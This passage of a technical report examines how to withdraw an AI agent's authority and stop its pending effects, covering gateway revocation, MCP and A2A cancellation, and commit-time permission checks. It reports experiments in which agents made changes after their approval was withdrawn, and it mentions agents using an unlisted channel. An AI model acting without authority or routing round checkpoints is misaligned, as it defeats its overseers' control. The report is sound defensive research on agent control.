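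R could retry the refused calls after the outage, since its token lasts 300 seconds. But in the live test with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent averaged fewer than two further calls per run once the gateway started refusing. If R gives up as quickly, a 25-second refusal would end tasks instead of delaying them. The refusal would affect the 200 copies already running and about 125 that start during it. The gateway can reduce the damage by indicating that the refusal is temporary, so that the platform pauses R until the connection returns.

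Liu and colleagues simulated a strict version of the rule, in which gateways check a token's status before every call and refuse the call if they get no answer. When delivery to 20% of the gateways was blocked, a fifth of the service for legitimate users was unavailable. The checks also required 600 messages per gateway, compared with 12 for a design based on regular confirmations and eight for push combined with repair. The confirmation design left no record that a gateway had received a particular revocation, so an auditor would have to infer from the elapsed time that the gateway had stopped accepting the token.

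Liu and colleagues do not recommend one policy for all systems. A gateway can also fail open for harmless operations and closed for others. For example, M's gateway could let M keep formatting the report but block all outgoing email until a new confirmation arrives.

The case for refusing tokens when the gateway loses contact with the issuer is stronger if an attacker might be blocking the issuer's messages. A thief who can block them can use a stolen token for longer if the gateway fails open (keeps accepting tokens), but soon loses the use of it if the gateway fails closed (refuses them). Failing closed does let the thief stop everyone's work by blocking the messages, so a company that fears sabotage more than theft might choose to fail open.

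### Why no protocol can inform an unreachable gateway

Retries, a second network connection and copies of the revocation list on other machines make it more likely that a revocation notice arrives, but they cannot guarantee it. Suppose the mail gateway loses its connections to the issuer, the receiver and the other gateways, but M can still reach it. The gateway can base its decisions only on its own clock, messages it received earlier and M's calls. These are the same whether or not the issuer has just revoked M's token, so the gateway has to treat M's next call the same way in both cases. It must either risk accepting a call from a revoked agent or risk refusing one from a legitimate agent.

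A better protocol cannot remove this choice, because no message arrives. The company can only decide in advance which mistake it prefers, by setting how long the gateway may continue without confirmation.

If no receipt arrives, the issuer cannot tell whether the revocation or only the receipt was lost. It should send the revocation again, which does no harm if the gateway already has it, and report the gateway as unconfirmed until a receipt arrives. Under the five-second rule, the issuer can still rely on the gateway to refuse M once the last confirmation expires.

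If the company has no such rule, it can try to stop M somewhere else. An administrator might end M's process, change the password that the gateway uses for the mail server, or shut down the mail server's outgoing connection. Each of these works only if the administrator can reach the relevant machine, and the last two also stop everyone else's email. The manager's company can't do any of this for tools at T's company and would have to telephone someone there.

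## Work that continues after the agent and its credential are gone

Suppose every gateway has confirmed that it refuses M's token, and M has exited. Earlier that evening, M scheduled a payment reminder on the mail server for eight the next morning, addressed to supplier 114, which owes the company a refund. M also reserved a translation slot for nine with T's company, which charges when a slot begins. Both services checked M's permission when they accepted these requests, and neither needs M's token again. The reminder therefore still goes out at eight, and the company owes T's company for the slot at nine.

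Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use permission. Agents and tokens are carriers, but so are several things that an administrator could easily overlook when withdrawing M's access:

| Carrier | Example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| queued job | the payment reminder | the mail server sends it at eight |
| timer | a rule that repeats the reminder every Monday | a new reminder each week |
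| callback, a request to contact an address when something happens | T's company reports a finished translation to the mailing program | the program mails the translation to suppliers |
| reservation | the translation slot | T's company charges for it at nine |
| accepted operation | a deposit for the slot that a bank is processing | the bank completes the payment |

Ending M can make these carriers harder to find. If M kept the reservation number only in its own notes, there may be nobody at the manager's company who knows which slot to cancel.

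### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

An administrator who does find the slot can ask T's company to cancel it. If M reserved it through an MCP tool, the server may have replied with a task, a record of unfinished work that M's side can look up by its identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a draft extension, contains the current rules for these records and describes cancellation as cooperative. The server must acknowledge a valid request to cancel, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as "working", and it may end as "completed" if the work finished first.

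The same draft lets the client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the request. That suits a client that only wants to stop waiting, but an administrator needs the task's identifier to find out whether the slot still exists. The server may also discard its record once the task's time to live has passed. Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, the proposal behind this draft, moves tasks out of the core protocol, so a server can follow MCP without offering task records.

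Ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests return their result directly and have a different cancellation message from tasks. The MCP core draft describes this message as an indication that an earlier request should end. Over a web connection, closing the response stream also counts as cancellation. M's exit may therefore cancel its ordinary requests, but cancelling a task requires the task's own cancel message.

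Even a server that receives the message may let the work finish. In the Ruby software for the Model Context Protocol, the server does not forcibly stop a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check whether it should stop. If the tool returns after the server has registered the cancellation, the server does not send the reply. So a tool that never checks could complete the reservation without anyone at the manager's company hearing about it.

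A2A's wording also leaves room for work to continue after a cancel request. The method for cancelling a task has been called CancelTask since version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. A copy of the specification published by General Intelligence Systems includes an error for tasks that can't be cancelled, so a refusal is a normal response. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on its platform, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The absence of updates is poor evidence that nothing will happen, because a slot that T's company still holds would produce no updates before nine either.

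The problem also exists inside a single company's software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) reported that actions could still take effect after someone had cancelled a run in widely used agent frameworks.

### Closing everything that depends on one authorisation

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 preprint starts from the permission instead of the agent. They ask whether anything that depends on one root authorisation, here the manager's approval of the supplier report, can still cause a new effect. If nothing can, they call the authorisation quiescent, and the property root-scoped quiescence. Other work may continue. The procedure goes like this:

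1. **Retire the authorisation.** A permanent ledger gives each root authorisation a version number. The company retires version 1 of the manager's approval and, in the same step, fixes the list of services, gateways and message channels that work under it could reach.
2. **Stop new grants.** From then on, the issuer refuses to create, delegate, reactivate or widen any permission under version 1. This does not yet stop the reminder or the slot, which already have the permission they need.
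3. **Place barriers.** Each service where effects commit records a barrier in its own log. After that entry, it refuses every operation that relies on version 1. For each operation it accepted earlier, it issues a receipt.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has a unique identifier. Each one sent under version 1 must have exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
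5. **Combine the reports.** A separate program checks the evidence from all the services and answers closed, not closed or unknown.

The log position in step 3 avoids disputes about whose clock is right. If k is an accepted operation under the old version and b is the barrier, the rule at each service is

position of k < position of b

For example, if the mail server's barrier is entry 430 in its log, the server must refuse an old-version operation that would become entry 431, even if M prepared the operation hours before the manager withdrew approval. No one has to compare the mail server's log with the issuer's.

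Step 4 is necessary because two correct reports can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose M's last message, a request to extend the translation slot, is in transit when the company retires the approval. The manager's company reports that it has nothing left to send, and T's company reports that it has dealt with everything it received. The request then arrives and extends the slot, unless T's company has a barrier in place. Counting messages is not enough either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in the total.

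The final answer is "not closed" if any evidence shows that a carrier is still live, even if other reports are missing. It is "unknown" if nothing is known to be live but a report is missing, outdated or contradictory. Waiting does not turn either answer into "closed". Liu and colleagues describe six stages from issuer to effect, which would cover M's token at every gateway. This procedure also has to cover the reminder, which no longer depends on the token.

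Even if the answer is "closed", the supplier may still receive the reminder, depending on where the commit point is. If the mail server checks permission again before sending, the commit point is at eight in the morning, and the barrier stops the reminder. If it checks only when M adds the reminder to the queue, the commit point is then, and nobody can refuse the reminder later. Zhu and Wang treat later delivery as part of the same commitment, so the mail server would issue a receipt for the reminder, and the answer could be "closed" even though the email would still go out. The manager would have to read the receipts as well as the answer before assuring the supplier that no reminder is coming.

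### Moving shared work to another authorisation

Suppose the purchasing manager has also approved the translation slot, because a contract needs translating that morning. Under VERA's surviving-path rule, an agent with another valid path keeps its access. Zhu and Wang also require someone to move the reservation explicitly to the purchasing manager's approval, because M made it under the finance manager's approval, which is the one on record. Until someone changes the record, the slot still depends on the finance manager's retired authorisation.

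For a valid move, the software must do all of the following in one indivisible step:

- confirm that the purchasing manager's approval is current and sufficient by itself
- make the permission decision again under that approval
- keep the remaining operation and its permitted effects exactly the same
- record the new approval and issue a receipt that works only once

If the slot had needed both managers' approval, the purchasing manager's approval alone could not have moved it. Work that M started through the slot does not automatically move with it. Each piece of work needs its own receipt, unless the step that moves the slot also covers that piece.

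Without these conditions, a company could easily continue forbidden work by relabeling it. A two-hour slot for the whole supplier report might become a slot "for purchasing", although the purchasing manager had approved only one hour for a contract. Requiring an exact match prevents this, but the purchasing manager may have to make a new reservation when the old one differs slightly from what they approved.

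### What the 17 tests show

Zhu and Wang built the procedure as a small program and ran 17 cases. Seven test whether an effect that a worker has already scheduled can still happen. In the simplest, the worker reports that the effect is ready, the controller sends a cancellation request, and the worker acknowledges the request but then submits the effect anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
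|---|---|---|
| requested cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| retired the authorisation, without a barrier | 1 | accepted |
| retired it and placed a barrier | 2 | refused in both |
| did the same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | refused |
| did the same while another process held an old copy of the records | 1 | refused |

The comparison isolates the barrier well because the worker had scheduled the same kind of effect before the controller acted. The other ten cases include a message still in transit, a service without a barrier, and a move to a second authorisation. All 17 cases had the expected outcome.

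A separate program, which shares no code with the first, then checked the recorded traces and reached the same result on all 17. To test this checker, Zhu and Wang altered recorded traces in 44 ways, for example so that a message was sent after the retirement. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a mismatch would not give the change away, and the checker still rejected all 44.

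But Zhu and Wang wrote the procedure, the cases and the expected outcomes themselves, so the perfect scores mainly show that the program follows its own rules. No real provider took part, and the program sent no network requests and made no payments. It only wrote harmless entries to a local file. The tests therefore cannot show whether a mail company or a translation service could install such a barrier, how long the reports would take to arrive, or how often the answer would be "unknown". Their proof that the procedure never gives a false "closed" covers more situations than the tests, but it assumes that the barriers work and that the list of services is complete.

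### Checking permission again at the commit point

A service can also prevent unwanted effects without a shutdown procedure, by checking at the commit point whether each effect still has permission. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. He first posted the preprint in July 2026 and has since revised it. For the payment reminder, the mail server would check five conditions at eight in the morning:

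- **A live grant.** The manager's approval of this reminder is still in force.
- **Current premises.** The facts behind the approval still hold, for example that the supplier has not paid.
- **Completed dependencies.** Any required earlier step, such as a review of the text, has finished.
- **An exact match.** The text and recipient are the ones the manager approved.
- **An eligible path.** Nobody has cancelled the part of the job that produced the reminder.

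All five conditions must be met within one justification. Suppose the manager approves a reminder for 900 euros. The accounts department then corrects the amount to 600. The manager approves the new amount but soon withdraws that second approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find a live approval (the first) and an approval based on the correct amount (the second), and send a reminder that no live approval covers. If another justification meets all five conditions, the effect may go ahead even though an approval outside it has lapsed.

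Checking permission and carrying out the action must also form one indivisible step. In one experiment, a program asked an approval service for permission and then sent a change to a separate ticket service. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval between these two steps, the change still went through in all 15 runs. Rechecking closer to the change, but still as a separate step, also failed in all 15 runs.

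When different organisations control the approval and the effect, the approval service can instead issue a permit that works once, for one exact effect, and expires soon. The other service uses up the permit in the same step as the effect. A permit can outlive a withdrawal of the original approval, but only for a limited time:

longest delay = τ + 2ε

Here τ is the permit's lifetime and ε is the maximum error of either service's clock. With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds and clocks accurate to one millisecond, the limit is 302 milliseconds. Shorter lifetimes reduce stale authority, but permits can expire before use. In a test on two cloud machines, where simultaneous requests changed different records, 96.75% of the changes finished with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds and all of them finished with 300. Selecting and checking a justification took on average less than a millisecond longer than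 a simpler check with the same rules, so speed is not a major obstacle, at least between machines in one data centre.

### How agents behave when approval disappears

A check at the commit point would matter less if agents reliably noticed withdrawn approvals. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a change to a local service. The instructions allowed each change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After an agent had begun preparing or making the change, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. For each model and experimental condition, the table shows how many of 36 runs completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service did not check permission itself.

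| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The last row has smaller totals because Anthropic's interface declined the other requests under its rules on cybersecurity.

The numbers in the first column are high partly because of the study's design, since an agent without a signal often could not learn of the withdrawal. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the withdrawal. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 without authority, and Gemma completed 13. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen did worse, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures it had requested the change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive.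 A status tool helped only the agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the withdrawal in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12.

In runs where the service did check permission, no unauthorised change went through. Santos-Grueiro points out that this was certain from the start, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The more informative results are that the check refused no legitimate changes and that agents could often continue after a refusal. In 42 runs per model, the agent still had an authorised way to finish, such as completing a required earlier step or correcting a request that no longer matched its approval. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 runs and Qwen in 9.

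In a further experiment, agents using OpenHands, software for coding agents, had to fix two real programming faults and then publish the code. When the release service checked only that the target had not changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to the live system in all 12 runs after their permission had been silently withdrawn. With the permission check, they published there in none of 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, they then published to a test system, for which they had separate approval. Their instructions named that alternative, so the result does not show that agents would find one for themselves. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing.

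Authority is sometimes withdrawn too late for any agent to notice. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, after a person approves a pending call, the software runs it without consulting the model again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts behind the request before the call ran. All 28 affected calls, across 23 runs, made their changes without authority. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28.

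Measuring success by completed tasks would hide changes that agents make after losing permission. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing benchmark, five models made 13 such changes, and the official scoring gave full credit for all of them.

Published security notices suggest that real products have related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had already fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. In the other five, an approval still applied after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

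Commit-time authorization would stop M's reminder at eight, but the manager could not use it the evening before to find out whether anything else was pending. The manager can find that out through the shutdown procedure, which could use commit-time checks as its barriers.

### Does every effect pass a known checkpoint?

Zhu and Wang's proposal assumes a complete list of the services and channels that the retired authorisation can reach. Santos-Grueiro's assumes that every protected effect goes through a service that performs the check, and his formal model includes a counterexample in which a single write outside that service takes effect without permission.

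The assumption is reasonable for R, because its only tool reads invoices and the platform can block every other connection. It is much less safe for an agent with a web browser. If M could open any website to look up supplier addresses, it could also type the reminder into supplier 114's contact form, bypassing the mail server. OpenAI's test agents did something comparable when they turned an internal software store into a message board. A list of message channels drawn up beforehand would probably have omitted the store.

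A checkpoint can also let an effect through because it recognises only part of it. If M saves a file to a folder and another program emails the folder's contents every night, the file gateway allows the save as a permitted write, and the email goes out under the nightly program's own authority. To catch this, the company would have to know about the nightly program and treat saving to that folder as sending mail. Reading can have effects too. If M names the supplier when asking T's company for a price, it discloses that name even if it never books a slot.

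Finally, the check can test only the conditions written into the policy. If the rules for reminders do not mention disputed debts, the mail server will send a reminder about one. Adding more conditions can make the check too strict. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, any change to a ticket invalidated its approval, so the service refused some changes because of fields that the agent had never read.

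A company can bring the assumption closer to true by blocking all outgoing connections except those through its gateways and by keeping passwords where agents cannot reach them. A call to a forgotten service then fails, which someone is likely to notice, instead of having an unchecked effect. However, agents lose general tools such as an open browser, and the guarantee still does not cover U's tools, which are outside the company's boundary.

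### When a provider offers no barrier or status query

Suppose T's company accepts reservations but offers no way to list them, check their status or refuse them later. The company may have dropped M's slot or may still charge for it at nine, and the manager's company would see the same thing either way. Zhu and Wang prove that no one with only this evidence can recognise every closed authorisation without sometimes declaring a live one closed. The correct answer is therefore "unknown", no matter how many other services have reported.

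That answer may be common when agents work with outside companies, and a manager who sees it on every report will probably start to ignore it. Listing the responsible provider and what it could still do helps. A bank transfer whose status is unknown deserves a phone call, but a 50-euro translation slot may not.

An enforced expiry can replace a barrier. If T's company guarantees that unconfirmed reservations lapse after 12 hours, the manager can wait for that deadline. Zhu and Wang accept this only if the provider's clock is trustworthy and the deadline also covers any work that results from the reservation. The time to live on an MCP task only sets how long the server keeps the record, so it doesn't guarantee that the work stops.

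The manager's company can also move the commit point to a system it controls. For example, it could pay for slots only through its own payment gateway, which would check the manager's approval before releasing the money. T's company might still hold the slot and send an invoice, but it could not take payment. For effects that nobody can undo, it is safer to let agents use only providers that ask for confirmation immediately before acting.

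### Repairing effects that have already happened

Retiring the manager's approval does not recall an email that M sent before the barrier. Zhu and Wang record such effects and leave their reversal to a separate process. In a similar process, which database designers call compensation, a new action makes up for an old one as far as possible. The company can cancel a slot and perhaps pay a fee, or ask a bank to return a transfer, but for an email it can usually only send a correction.

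The barrier should come before the repair. If the company sends supplier 114 an apology at seven while the mistaken reminder is still in the queue, the supplier receives the reminder an hour after the apology. Once the barrier is in place, someone can check the receipts for messages the mail server accepted earlier and decide which ones need a correction.

The repair also needs its own permission. The manager's old approval is no longer valid, and reviving it would bring back everything that depended on it. The manager could instead authorise a new agent to send one particular correction to the suppliers on the list. Nobody can take back a correction once it is sent, so the mail server should check each one at the commit point, like any other email.
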